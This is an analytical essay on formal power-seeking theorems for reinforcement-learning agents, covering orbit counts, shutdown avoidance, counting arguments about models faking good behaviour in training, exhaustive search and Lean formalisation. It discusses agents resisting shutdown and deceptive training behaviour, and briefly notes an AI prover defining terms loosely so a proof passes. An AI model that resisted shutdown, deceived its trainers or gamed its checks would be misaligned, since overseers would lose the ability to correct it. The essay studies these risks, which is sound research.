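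### Why weigh every goal equally?

When a goal is random, the count predicts behaviour well. A commenter on one of Turner's online posts described an experiment with a chess engine, a program that looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach. The experimenters replaced the scores with random numbers and had the engine play itself. The side that looked further ahead consistently won. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain an extreme score, so the deeper search favoured moves that kept its pieces mobile, which is useful in chess whatever the scores are.

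Nobody deliberately gives an AI system a random goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify a good goal, but reply that it may still be hard to find one whose optimal policies don't seek power in harmful ways. As a simple model, suppose the designers aim for a goal that accepts shutdown, but with probability e they make an error and the agent gets a random member of the orbit. If e is 3 per cent and there are two outcomes besides shutdown, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 2 per cent. If there are a thousand others, the probability is still just under 3 per cent. Moving from a 2-to-1 tendency to a 1,000-to-1 tendency therefore matters much less than the error rate, which the theorems don't estimate. Mistakes also aren't usually random shuffles. For example, the agent in CoinRun that ran past the coin had learned something close to the intended goal.

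Gallow has answered critics of his distribution by asking which one they would use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to keep the idea of a random goal, but others reject the idea itself. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked a different argument of this type, which holds that trained systems will probably fake good behaviour during training because so many possible goals would lead them to. They replied that, as with the photograph classifier, counting the functions that fit the training data would wrongly predict failure on new data. They traced the error to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them.

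Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things. Training chooses a network's parameters, and many parameter settings can compute the same function. If simple functions correspond to more settings, then counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report on such deception was a main target, had already distinguished a strict counting argument from a "hazy" one and put more weight on the hazy one. In the hazy version, the large number of goals that would lead to faking is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't determine a probability.

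Hubinger's reply successfully defends counting as a method, but it doesn't directly support the orbit theorems, which count reward functions. Members of the same orbit may correspond to very different numbers of parameter settings. A participant in the discussion of Turner's post argued that a preference for simple goals would barely weaken the theorems' conclusion, because a swapped goal is only slightly more complex than the original, but later withdrew the argument. As before, the extra bits needed to specify one of many swaps can cancel the advantage of having many swaps. The hazy version of the counting argument fits the theorems better. The theorems give a reason to check whether an agent would resist shutdown before relying on it to comply, but they don't quantify the risk.

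### Goals over states and goals over histories

All these counts assume that goals rank the final states an agent might reach. Suppose an agent makes three moves, each left or right. Moving left first shuts it down, which leaves one possible final state. Moving right first keeps it running, and its next two moves take it to one of four others. If the goal gives the five states different values, staying on is better in 96 of the 120 ways to assign those values.

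If the goal instead ranks complete sequences of moves, there are eight to rank, four beginning with left and four with right. After shutdown the agent's moves change nothing in the world, but a goal over sequences can still tell them apart. Switching the first move pairs each left sequence with a right one. The best sequence therefore begins with left in 20,160 of the 40,320 arrangements of eight different values and with right in the other 20,160, so the tendency disappears even though the environment is the same.

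Turner worked out the general pattern in an online post. His comparison also includes goals that rank everything the agent observes along the way. To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent that stays on sets a lamp to lit or unlit at each later move, and the final state records only the last setting. The table gives the outcome counts when the agent makes ten moves in all.

| What the goal ranks | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after staying on |
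|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 2 |
| Complete histories of observations | 1 | 512 |
| Complete sequences of actions | 512 | 512 |

Goals over observation histories therefore produce a far stronger tendency than goals over states, and goals that also distinguish actions produce none in a deterministic environment like this one. Turner concluded that an optimal agent with a random goal of this last kind would appear to be twitching at random. In 2023 he added a note calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because it treats reward functions as goals and assumes policies are optimal.

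The result for action sequences depends on whether, by convention, a sequence stops when the agent shuts down. If it does, on the grounds that a machine that is off takes no actions, there is again one option on the left and four on the right. Gallow's game with the prizes works like this, which is why Sia tends to wait even though her desires can concern her own acts. The opposite convention, in which sequences continue after shutdown, can also enter through the states. If a modeller adds a log of past moves to each state and lets the log continue after shutdown, goals over states become goals over action sequences.

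Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has made a related point about coherence arguments, which aim to show that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is coherent, because some utility function ranks it above every other. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Coherence alone therefore doesn't make an agent goal-directed. In the three-move example, each of the eight sequences is the best one under an eighth of the arrangements, so we can't predict anything about the agent's first move from the assumption that it maximises something.

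*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but objects that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Other critics have replied that the goals the argument relies on would not survive training. An agent could in principle value going round in circles for its own sake, but a training process that grades results would penalise the wasted effort. This reply is good where training grades results, as when a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, but has less force where training grades each action separately, for example by whether a supervisor approves of it. Shah has since said that the success of reinforcement learning makes him expect powerful systems to be more goal-directed than he once did, though he doesn't regard the question as settled.

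Real agents may well care about their actions as well as the results. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's attitude to its own actions, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so such attitudes should weaken the tendency to seek power without reversing it. This is what happens in the fork example. If the agent also has a random preference for each turn, drawn from the same normal distribution as the values of *a*, *b* and *c*, the probability of going right falls from 0.67 to about 0.62. As these preferences grow stronger, the probability approaches one half but never drops below it. But if designers can train an agent to dislike seizing power, that symmetry no longer holds, and the agent may turn left far more often than we would expect from the count.

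## What can exhaustive search over small environments settle?

Several general claims in the earlier sections failed on examples small enough to check by hand. A program can check such examples much faster, and for some questions it can check all of them. (As before, the counts and arguments below are unpublished hand calculations, except where they come from a named source.)

### More POWER, but optimal less often

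An action that leads to more POWER can be optimal for fewer goals, as Turner and colleagues show with a single small environment. In their Proposition B.1, each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, and γ is 1. Going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. But north is optimal with probability 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3.

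The following simple environment has these numbers. North leads to a lookout, where the agent can stay or walk on to a junction. North-east leads straight to the junction, from which the agent goes to b or c and stays there. From the lookout, the agent can get the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. From the junction, it can get the best of two, which averages 2/3.

At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues call an action optimal if it is optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1. Such an agent first maximizes its long-run average reward, then breaks ties by the reward it collects on the way. If b has the highest of the three rewards, the agent can reach b by either route, but going north makes it spend a step at the lookout instead of at b. It therefore goes north only if the lookout has the highest reward.

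When the five rewards are all different, 80 of the 120 reward assignments in every orbit favor north-east, and the other 40 do not. But the lookout has at least as much POWER as the junction under every distribution, because an agent at the lookout can still go to the junction.

Proposition B.4 extends the result to orbits. The independent uniform distribution is the only member of its orbit, so a claim about most members of every orbit would have to hold for that distribution. Proposition B.1 shows that the claim fails for it.

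### Software for computing POWER

Turner and colleagues also published code that computes POWER and the probability that an action is optimal in small deterministic environments with independent uniform rewards. Its output can refute a claim about most distributions, as in Proposition B.4, but can't confirm one, because the code covers only one orbit.

Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI computed POWER in larger environments for a series of posts called *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, with help from Simon Suo on the concepts and code. The environments are gridworlds in which an agent moves between neighbouring cells or stays where it is. The program draws reward functions at random, solves each one by value iteration, and averages the results.

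On a 3-by-3 grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. In a 7-by-7 maze, a short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at every junction, less in a corridor, and least at a dead end. As γ rises, POWER concentrates near the middle of the maze, and the same happens on an irregular grid of 220 cells. In a later post, Harris put two agents on one grid, where they could not share a cell. A far-sighted agent then had more POWER where it could trap the other in a dead-end corridor, although trapping it would have meant standing at the entrance and giving up some of its own options.

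These figures are estimates for one distribution and a few maps. They are useful for suggesting patterns, which an exact calculation can then test. For example, Harris remarks that POWER always increases as the agent becomes more far-sighted. That is true on his grids, where an agent that finds a good cell can stay in it. But an example from Turner and colleagues shows that it isn't true everywhere. In their example, the agent can stay in its present state or move to a neighbouring one, from which it must come straight back. Its POWER is

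(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ),

which falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is 1. A short-sighted agent cares only about its next step, which it can spend in the better of the two states. A far-sighted agent that prefers the neighbouring state can be there only half the time.

### Checking every orbit at once

There are infinitely many orbits, but a finite calculation can cover them all for one fixed environment and discount rate. The environment has finitely many deterministic policies, and the value of each is a weighted sum of the rewards. Whether a goal favours left or right depends on which of these sums are larger, and each comparison is a linear inequality. There are finitely many inequalities, so there are finitely many combinations of which hold and which fail. For each combination, a program can count how many goals in the orbit favour each side and use linear programming to check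 whether any real rewards produce that combination.

Take the original fork, where going right passes through a junction, and let γ = 1/2. Going left is better if the reward at *a* is above the average of the junction's reward and the better of *b* and *c*. If the five rewards are all different, the vote depends on ten comparisons, one for each set of three rewards. Each comparison checks whether the middle reward is above, below or equal to the average of the other two. This gives at most 3^10 = 59,049 patterns, which a computer could check quickly.

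In this case we don't need the computer. Raising a middle reward above the average can only help left. Left therefore does best when all ten middle rewards are above the average, as in the orbit of 1000, 999, 990, 900 and 0, where it wins by 70 to 50. It does worst when all ten are below the average, as in the orbit of 1000, 100, 10, 1 and 0, where it loses by 90 to 30. Every other orbit with five different rewards lies between these extremes.

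We can use the same fork to answer a question about far-sighted agents that Turner and colleagues leave to future work, namely how their average-reward results relate to optimal behaviour at discount rates just below 1. At γ = 1, every orbit of five different rewards favours right by 80 to 40. No γ below 1 guarantees this split for every orbit. At γ = 0.99, for example, the rewards 0, −1, −1,000, −1,000,000 and −1,000,000,000 favour left by 70 to 50. Going right includes a visit to the junction, and a bad enough reward there outweighs any later advantage. The same happens at higher γ if the rewards are spaced further apart. Each orbit does reach 80 to 40 once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the orbit.

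If we leave γ unspecified, the comparisons are no longer linear. Left is better at the fork when

R(a) > (1 − γ) × R(junction) + γ × max(R(b), R(c)),

where γ multiplies a reward, and longer roads bring in higher powers of γ. Questions about polynomial inequalities in real numbers are still decidable, by a method that Alfred Tarski discovered, but the cost rises so steeply with the number of unknowns that even a few states can be too many.

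### How many small environments are there?

With n labelled states and two deterministic actions available in each state, there are n^(2n) possible environments. Many differ only in the names of their states or actions, and the last column gives a lower bound on how many remain if we ignore names.

| States | Labelled environments | Different environments, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 417 |
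| 5 | 9,765,625 | 6,329 |
| 6 | about 2.2 billion | 119,120 |

A computer can handle all of these, even if it has to examine many reward patterns for each one.

Random transitions are much harder to search exhaustively because probabilities can take infinitely many values. If we allow only multiples of 1/10, each action in a four-state environment has 286 possible sets of probabilities. With two actions in each state, there are 286^8, or about 4.5 × 10^19, environments. This search would also miss the slip of 0.001 that reversed an orbit in an earlier section. A program could instead treat the probabilities as unknowns, but it would again have to solve polynomial inequalities.

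### What it takes to prove a general claim

A search can disprove a general claim by finding a counterexample, but if it finds none, the claim may still fail in a larger environment. For example, if the traveller misses each step with probability 0.1, the tendency to end up on the right first fails at seven steps. If that probability is 0.01, the tendency first fails at 69 steps, far beyond the reach of any search like those in the table.

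A search can prove a general claim only with the help of a lemma that reduces large cases to small ones. Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' preferences, have found such lemmas. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, used them to prove Arrow's theorem. The theorem concerns rules that combine several voters' rankings into a single ranking. With two or more voters and at least three alternatives, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

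1. If every voter ranks x above y, the rule does too.
2. The order the rule gives x and y depends only on how the voters order x and y.
3. No voter is a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the result.

Tang and Lin suppose that some rule meets these conditions for many voters and alternatives, and then make it smaller. To remove an alternative, they put it at the bottom of every voter's ranking, apply the rule, and delete the alternative from the result. To remove a voter, they make two voters always agree. They prove that, with a suitable choice of alternative or voters, the smaller rule still meets all three conditions. Repeating these steps gives a rule for two voters and three alternatives.

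There are 6^36 rules of that size (about 10^28), which is too many to list, so the program builds rules piece by piece and abandons each one as soon as it breaks a condition. In less than a second, it finds that only two rules meet the first two conditions, and both have a dictator.

When Tang and Lin dropped the first condition, the program found only 94 rules, few enough to look through one by one. The pattern they saw led them to a new theorem, which they proved by a similar reduction. The base case is larger for Sen's theorem about individual liberty. Tang and Lin's lemma removes alternatives only until four are left, so the program has to check four alternatives as well as three.

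Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, proved a lemma that covers many impossibility theorems. They studied how a person who ranks single objects might rank sets of objects, for example when each of two actions has several possible results. The lemma applies to conditions which say that something is true of all objects or sets, or that a given set has a member with some property. A ranking that meets such conditions still meets them after we discard some objects and every set that contains them. So if no ranking of sets meets the conditions for six objects, none does for seven or more.

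The lemma does not cover the condition that at least three objects exist, because discarding objects can make that condition false. The lemma can also fail for conditions that mention the set of all objects, because discarding every object outside a smaller set turns that set into the set of all objects.

Geist and Endriss then searched about a million combinations of 20 published conditions, for up to eight objects. With six objects, there are about 1.5 × 10^97 ways to rank the sets, too many to check one by one. Their program therefore turned each case into a logical formula and passed it to a SAT solver, which determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies it. The search took about a day and produced 84 impossibility theorems. One of them ruled out a combination of conditions that an earlier paper had claimed was consistent.

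### Is there a reduction lemma for power-seeking?

Geist and Endriss's lemma shows that a failure in a small case implies a failure in every larger one. We can test the same idea on the fork with the hidden coin, where going right is worth the average of b and c. If we add a fourth outcome, d, that the agent cannot reach, and use the rewards 10, 9.5, 9 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards to the outcomes. Left still wins more often, with 14 assignments to right's 8 and two ties.

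But adding an unreachable outcome can remove the failure. The rewards 10, 9 and 0 favour left by 4 to 2. If we add an unreachable outcome and a fourth reward of 1,000, the rewards favour right by 14 to 10, because the new reward can be assigned to *a*, b or c. A lemma would therefore have to let us choose the new reward, which is enough for this example. Any three of the rewards 1000, 999, 990, 900 and 0 favour left by 4 to 2, and we can extend the list by making each new gap below the top ten times as large as the last. Some orbit therefore favours left by 2 to 1 however many unreachable outcomes we add.

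A reachable outcome can remove the failure completely. Suppose *d* is behind a third door on the right, which the agent can recognise. Swapping *a* with *d* now turns the left option into one of the options on the right, so no orbit favours left.

To prove a tendency in general, we would need to show that every large counterexample contains a small one. Tang and Lin can remove an alternative because, under their second condition, the order of the others doesn't depend on it, but removing a state from an MDP can change how the remaining states compare. If we remove the junction from the fork at γ = 1/2, for example, the agent can reach *a*, b and c equally quickly, and the orbits that favoured left now favour right. The traveller example also shows that no fixed size limit would work for agents that make mistakes. Lowering the error rate can push the first failure past any such limit, so the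 limit would have to grow as the error rate falls.

Even without a reduction lemma, a small case can suggest a general proof. Turner and Tadepalli conjectured that fractional guarantees hold, so that with two final states on the left and three on the right, right should win by at least 3 to 2. Suppose the agent can reach each of the five states with certainty and chooses among them by a rule that depends only on their rewards. There are ten pairs of rewards that could end up on the left. Left wins for a pair only if the agent picks one of its two rewards with probability above 1/2. Any two such pairs must share a reward, since otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Listing the ten pairs shows that at most four can all overlap with one another. Ties aside, right therefore wins for at least six of the ten pairs, which gives the conjectured ratio of 3 to 2.

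The argument extends to k final states on the left and m on the right when m ≥ k. By the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, a standard result about overlapping sets, left's share of the vote is then at most k/(k + m). Leaving ties aside again, this proves the conjecture for final states that the agent can reach with certainty, but not for options that are lotteries.

### Partial observability without a deadline

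The best policy for a fully observable MDP is relatively easy to compute. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that linear programming finds a policy in polynomial time for many types of MDP whose states and transitions are listed explicitly.

Hidden states change this if there is no deadline. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no program can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy does better than a given threshold. This holds for discounted and undiscounted total reward, average reward, and the task of avoiding certain states.

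Their proof uses an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that move between states at random as they read a string of letters. No program can decide in general whether such a machine accepts some string with probability above a given level. An agent that learns nothing from its observations faces the same problem, because it can only choose a sequence of actions in advance.

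Undecidability means that no single method works for every case, but individual cases can still be easy. For example, the fork with the hidden coin has no deadline, yet we can count its vote by hand. The theorem also does not immediately show that orbit votes are undecidable, because it concerns one reward function at a time, while a vote combines the results for all members of an orbit.

Discounting also allows a partial solution, because a program can ignore rewards after a distant step, as it can with infinitely many states. If the two sides are too close to tell apart, the program can look further ahead, but if they are exactly equal it may never stop.

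With a deadline, exhaustive search always finishes, but it soon becomes slow. With two actions and two observations, there are 128 policies for three decisions, 32,768 for four, and about 2.1 billion for five.

### AI-guided search

When there are too many cases to check, a program can look for counterexamples where they seem most likely. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. The model then proposes further changes to the best programs. Mathematicians have used AlphaEvolve to look for new constructions and counterexamples.

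A limited literature search found no published attempt to apply this method to power-seeking theorems, but they seem well suited to it. The evaluator could score each environment and set of rewards by the number of orbit members that favour the smaller set of options minus the number that favour the larger. The method would be most useful for random transitions and long trajectories, where exhaustive search is infeasible. Anyone could verify a counterexample by repeating the count, regardless of how the model found it. Failing to find one would tell us less than an exhaustive search would, because a guided search skips most cases.

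The evaluator would have to be strict, because a search for high scores can also find environments that score well only through errors in the scoring. It should reject environments that don't meet the theorem's conditions, and it should calculate with exact fractions. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot distinguish a reward of 10 from a reward of 10 − 10^−17, so it could report a tie where one side is strictly better.

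## What can machine-checked proof settle?

An exhaustive search settles only the cases it covers. Most open questions about power-seeking concern all environments of a given kind, so settling them requires a proof. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the argument in a formal language, and a small core of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Most of the recent work below uses the proof assistant Lean and Mathlib, its library of definitions and theorems.

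(The worked arguments in this section are unpublished hand calculations, except where they come from a named source, and no proof assistant has checked them.)

### What the checker covers

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested whether AI systems could settle 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A program called Comparator checks each submission against a trusted copy of the conjecture. It accepts the submission only if the theorem and every definition behind it are unchanged, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel can replay the whole proof. Readers then have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment Comparator runs in, but not whoever wrote the proof.

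This strictness would help in reinforcement learning. Zhang (2025) argues in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* that convergence proofs in the field are easy to get wrong, citing a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum suggests that one of its major results is entirely wrong, and a textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. The power-seeking papers have smaller gaps. For example, Turner and Tadepalli's bandit proof uses an approximation that Lean would not accept without an explicit bound.

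People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set, a term with several definitions. An AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

Turner and Tadepalli's definition of an outcome lottery has a similar problem. They call it a "unit vector" with no negative entries, but they evidently mean that its entries add up to 1. A unit vector is usually a vector of length 1, which includes (0.6, 0.8), whose entries add up to 1.4, and excludes a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5). Their results hold for any vectors at all, so the kernel would accept a proof that used the literal definition, even though the theorem wouldn't be about lotteries.

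### Guarantees with nothing in them

A statement can also be faithful and still establish less than it seems to. Under Definition A.7, the swap that moves nothing lets a set contain a million copies of itself, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote. It also lets the set contain a million copies of each of its subsets. At the fork, Theorem A.13 therefore guarantees that goals favouring {b, c} over {b} outnumber the reverse by at least a million to one. For a maximiser with rewards 10, 5 and 0, two of the six ways to assign the rewards favour {b, c}, none favour {b}, and four are ties.

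The loophole can't make the theorem false. Suppose two of the copies are the same set, so that φ₁A = φ₂A = B′. The definition requires φ₁ to leave the second copy unchanged, so φ₁B′ = B′. But φ₁ is its own inverse, so φ₁B′ = A. Hence A = B′, so B contains A. An agent is then at least as likely to pick from B as from A, so no goal favours A over B and any ratio holds.

Turner and Tadepalli say that requiring the copies not to overlap would remove the problem but narrow their results. Suppose both branches of the fork also lead to a shared state d, so that the options are {a, d} on the left and {b, c, d} on the right. The right contains two copies of the left, {b, d} and {c, d}, which overlap in d. The 2-to-1 guarantee is informative here, because of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the states, 12 lead a maximiser to prefer the right, 6 lead it to prefer the left, and 6 produce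 a tie. Requiring only that no two copies are the same set would keep this case and rule out the million copies.

Ties are a more serious risk. A small mistake in a formal definition can make every member of an orbit tie, and such an orbit still satisfies "for most". In Lean, a function must return a value for every input of the right type, and Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as 0. The formula for POWER contains the factor (1 − γ)/γ, and Turner and colleagues use it only for γ strictly between 0 and 1, taking limits at the two ends. If a formal definition used the formula at the ends too, the factor would be 0 there, and so would the POWER of every state. Lean would then accept a proof that, at γ = 1, the junction has at least as much POWER as *a* for most distributions, even if the proof used nothing about the junction. With independent uniform rewards, the correct values at γ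 = 1 are 2/3 for the junction and 1/2 for *a*.

The average over goals has the same problem. Mathlib gives the value 0 to an integral that doesn't exist, so if the rewards had no finite average, every state would again tie. Turner and colleagues avoid this by considering only distributions with bounded rewards.

The best protection is to prove some test cases along with the theorem. For the orbit theorems, these could include the 4-to-2 split at the fork and the two POWER values above. It would also help to prove that the reverse claim fails, as the 2021 theorems do under a further condition.

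### What a formal version needs

Theorem 3.6 needs only the permutations of d items, a set Θ of parameters on which they act, and a function f that gives one number for A and one for B at each parameter. Turner and Tadepalli note that these numbers don't have to be probabilities. Mathlib already covers finite sets, permutations and group actions. There are only d! permutations, so every orbit is finite and the proof is a count. The count must include only the part of each orbit inside Θ, because some permutations may lead outside it, and this is the main detail to get right. Theorem A.13 also needs vectors and expected utilities, but no limits.

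The theorems about optimal policies in the 2021 paper need more. An option there is a visit distribution, which records the discounted time a policy spends in each state:

f(γ) = Σ γ^t × (the probability of being in each state at step t).

For example, going left at the fork gives a visit distribution of 1 for the start, γ/(1 − γ) for *a* and 0 elsewhere. For a fixed policy with transition matrix P, the visit distribution is a row of (I − γP)⁻¹. Someone formalising the theorems can therefore use matrix algebra instead of defining probabilities over infinite sequences of states.

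Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at γ = 1 as the limit of the optimal policies as γ approaches 1, so a formal version needs a proof that this limit exists. Each entry of (I − γP)⁻¹ is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and for a given reward function, the difference in value between any two policies is too. That difference is therefore either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many policies, their ranking stops changing beyond some γ below 1. If *a* has reward 5, *b* has 10 and every other state has 0, going right overtakes going left at γ = 1/2 and stays ahead.

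The theorems also involve distributions over reward functions. To speak of the probability that an action is optimal, we have to prove that the set of reward functions that make it optimal is measurable, meaning it can be assigned a probability. At a fixed γ below 1, the proof is easy because finitely many linear inequalities define the set.

A proof assistant could also check results from the searches in the previous section. To confirm a counterexample, the kernel only has to recount one orbit. A search that finds no counterexample is harder to check, because the kernel, which is much slower than an ordinary program, would have to repeat the whole search. Lean can run a compiled version of the search instead, but then the proof also depends on the compiler, and Adamczewski and Bloom's rules exclude such proofs.

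### What people have already formalised

Formal work on MDPs began in other proof assistants. Johannes Hölzl developed a general theory of Markov chains and MDPs in Isabelle. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified algorithms such as value iteration and policy iteration in Isabelle, and Vajjha and colleagues verified such algorithms in Coq in the CertRL project. Zhang points out that these planning methods involve no randomness, unlike learning methods, which have to rely on whatever experience they happen to get.

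Zhang used Lean to verify two learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning. Q-learning estimates how good each action is in each state and adjusts its estimates after every step. Zhang proved that in a finite MDP, under suitable conditions, the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. He started without knowing Lean and finished in three months of part-time work, with help from language models.

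*TorchLean* (2026) adds MDPs with continuous state spaces and defines a small gridworld entirely inside Lean. Harris's calculations of POWER used similar grids, so formalizing some of them looks feasible. But both Zhang and *TorchLean* assume γ < 1, and Theorem 6.13 concerns average reward, which needs separate groundwork.

A search for work since 2025 on MDPs and reinforcement learning in Lean found no formalisation of the power-seeking theorems. The search was not aimed at those theorems, so it could easily have missed one.

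Zhang's result bears on the conjecture that if training has a tendency in the limit, it already has it after a finite time. If one action is clearly best under every member of an orbit, then after enough training, Q-learning's preferred actions give the same vote as the optimal policy's. The result doesn't give a single time that works for all orbits, because it doesn't include a rate at which the estimates converge. Zhang thinks his method could be extended to convergence rates, but he hasn't formalised that.

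Zhang's theorem on temporal-difference learning also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which permanent shutdown rules out. Q-learning needs a similar assumption, since an agent that enters *a* and stays there forever can never learn about *b*. A trainer can restart the agent after each attempt, but the theorem then applies to an environment with restarts, where shutdown is not permanent. Applying it to an agent in use would take a further argument.

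### Sorting the open questions

The papers leave many questions open, and the table sorts the main ones by what is missing.

| Open question | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Does a procedure have a tendency after a finite time if its limit does? | The "rather mild conditions" |
| Do fractional guarantees, such as 3 to 2, hold in general? | A proof, and for lotteries a definition of a fractional copy |
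| Do the average-reward results carry over to γ just below 1? | A choice between one threshold for all goals and one for each |
| Do "almost similar" sets of options preserve the tendency? | A definition of "almost similar", and a precise conclusion |
| Does the tendency survive partial observability? | A choice of what to permute and which policies to allow |
| Do far-sighted agents accumulate resources at others' expense? | Definitions of resources, other agents and harm to them |
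| Are better training algorithms more retargetable? | Experiments |
| Do different reward functions train different internal goals? | Experiments |

The first three questions are precise enough, or nearly precise enough, to prove or refute. An earlier section gave a counterexample to the finite-time conjecture when it has no added conditions, and a short proof of the conjecture when convergence is uniform and the margin is fixed. Both should be easy to formalise. Finding conditions that real algorithms meet is harder.

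**Almost similar sets.** Suppose "almost similar" means that a swap matches the options to within ε. Then the claim that every orbit keeps its majority is false for every ε above 0. For example, when going right leads to d with a small probability ε, the rewards 10, 10 − ε², 10 − 5ε and 0 favour left by 14 to 10. The claim is true if it covers only orbits without near-ties, as the section on irregular environments showed.

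**Partial observability.** In at least one version of this question, the only difficulty is stating it. Suppose there are finitely many hidden states, rewards attach to those states, γ is below 1, and policies may depend on the whole history. Let A be the set of visit distributions available after going left, and B the set available after going right. Both sets can be infinite, so "best" here means the least upper bound of the values in a set. If a swap carries A into B, the chain of inequalities from the first section still holds, because it doesn't depend on the number of options. The orbits are finite because the number of states is, so at least as many goals in each orbit favour right as favour left, even without a deadline.

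The theorem covers the doors with the lamp, but not the fork with the hidden coin, where neither side contains a copy of the other. It is easy to prove once we assume a copy, but it doesn't establish which realistic environments contain one. The case of infinitely many hidden states also remains open.

**Resource accumulation.** Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources is hard even to state formally, because an MDP has only one agent and treats everyone else's behavior as part of the transition probabilities. Formalizing the conjecture would require defining which parts of the state are resources, who the other agents are, and what counts as harming them.

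These definitions have to refer to more than the agent's own options. Suppose the agent at the fork needs a key to go right. In one version it takes the only key, and in the other it makes a copy and leaves the original. Its options are the same in both versions, so right wins by 4 to 2 either way, but only taking the key leaves someone else without one. The theorem would therefore need a condition about rivalry, which none of the power-seeking theorems contain. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when, or even whether, seeking POWER tends to disempower others. They cite experiments that may suggest a definition. In these, agents that minimised a human player's "empowerment", a measure from information theory, behaved adversarially, and agents that maximised it were helpful.

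**Claims about training.** Turner and Tadepalli expect better reinforcement learning algorithms to be more retargetable, and they speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals. We could define "better" precisely, but the resulting theorem might have little to do with what they meant. For instance, if we called a Boltzmann agent better when its temperature is lower, Lean could check the earlier vote at the fork, where the better agent has the weaker tendency, but we would learn almost nothing about training neural networks.

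A proof can cover a training run only if someone has defined all of it mathematically. *TorchLean* states this limit explicitly. Its gridworld is defined in Lean, but other simulators run outside Lean and pass in records of what happened. Lean checks that a record has the right form and can then calculate with it, but it doesn't prove that the simulator is correct or that it resembles the world.

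### What AI provers can do

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had found on ten long-standing open problems. The model also wrote a Lean proof of each result, although people helped with the formalisation and the manuscripts. Proof assistants don't check attribution, and Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

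On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. It also says that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version, which leaves the rest dependent on human readers.

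OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the release doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom's test is a better measure of that because they fixed the problems in advance. Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the others none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. Bloom had picked problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, so these low scores don't mean the models would struggle with a counting argument a few lines long.

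Gaps in a prover's library can also make a result harder to formalise. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep result, whereas the Lean version had to prove it from first principles. Theorem 3.6 doesn't depend on anything so advanced. It would suit Lean's public leaderboard, though it may be too easy. The leaderboard is for hard formalisation problems that need at most a page or so of new definitions and preferably have a known informal proof. The finite-time result with its repaired conditions and the version for finitely many hidden states also look within reach of current systems. Theorem 6.13 would take more work, mostly on definitions and on basic facts about average reward.

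Language models are still worse at stating theorems formally than at proving them. In November 2025, Zhang judged that they were mostly good at proving statements someone had already formalised, but couldn't yet reliably translate theorems into formal language. Models have improved a lot since then. Adamczewski and Bloom used an automated process to draft 18 of their 68 formal statements, but Bloom reviewed each draft against the original problem.

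A reviewer can usually compare a draft formalization of an Erdős problem with a clear original statement, but nobody has yet stated the conjecture about resources precisely. If an AI system had to write the definitions as well as the proof, it could define harm to other agents so broadly that every environment qualified, and the kernel would still accept the proof.
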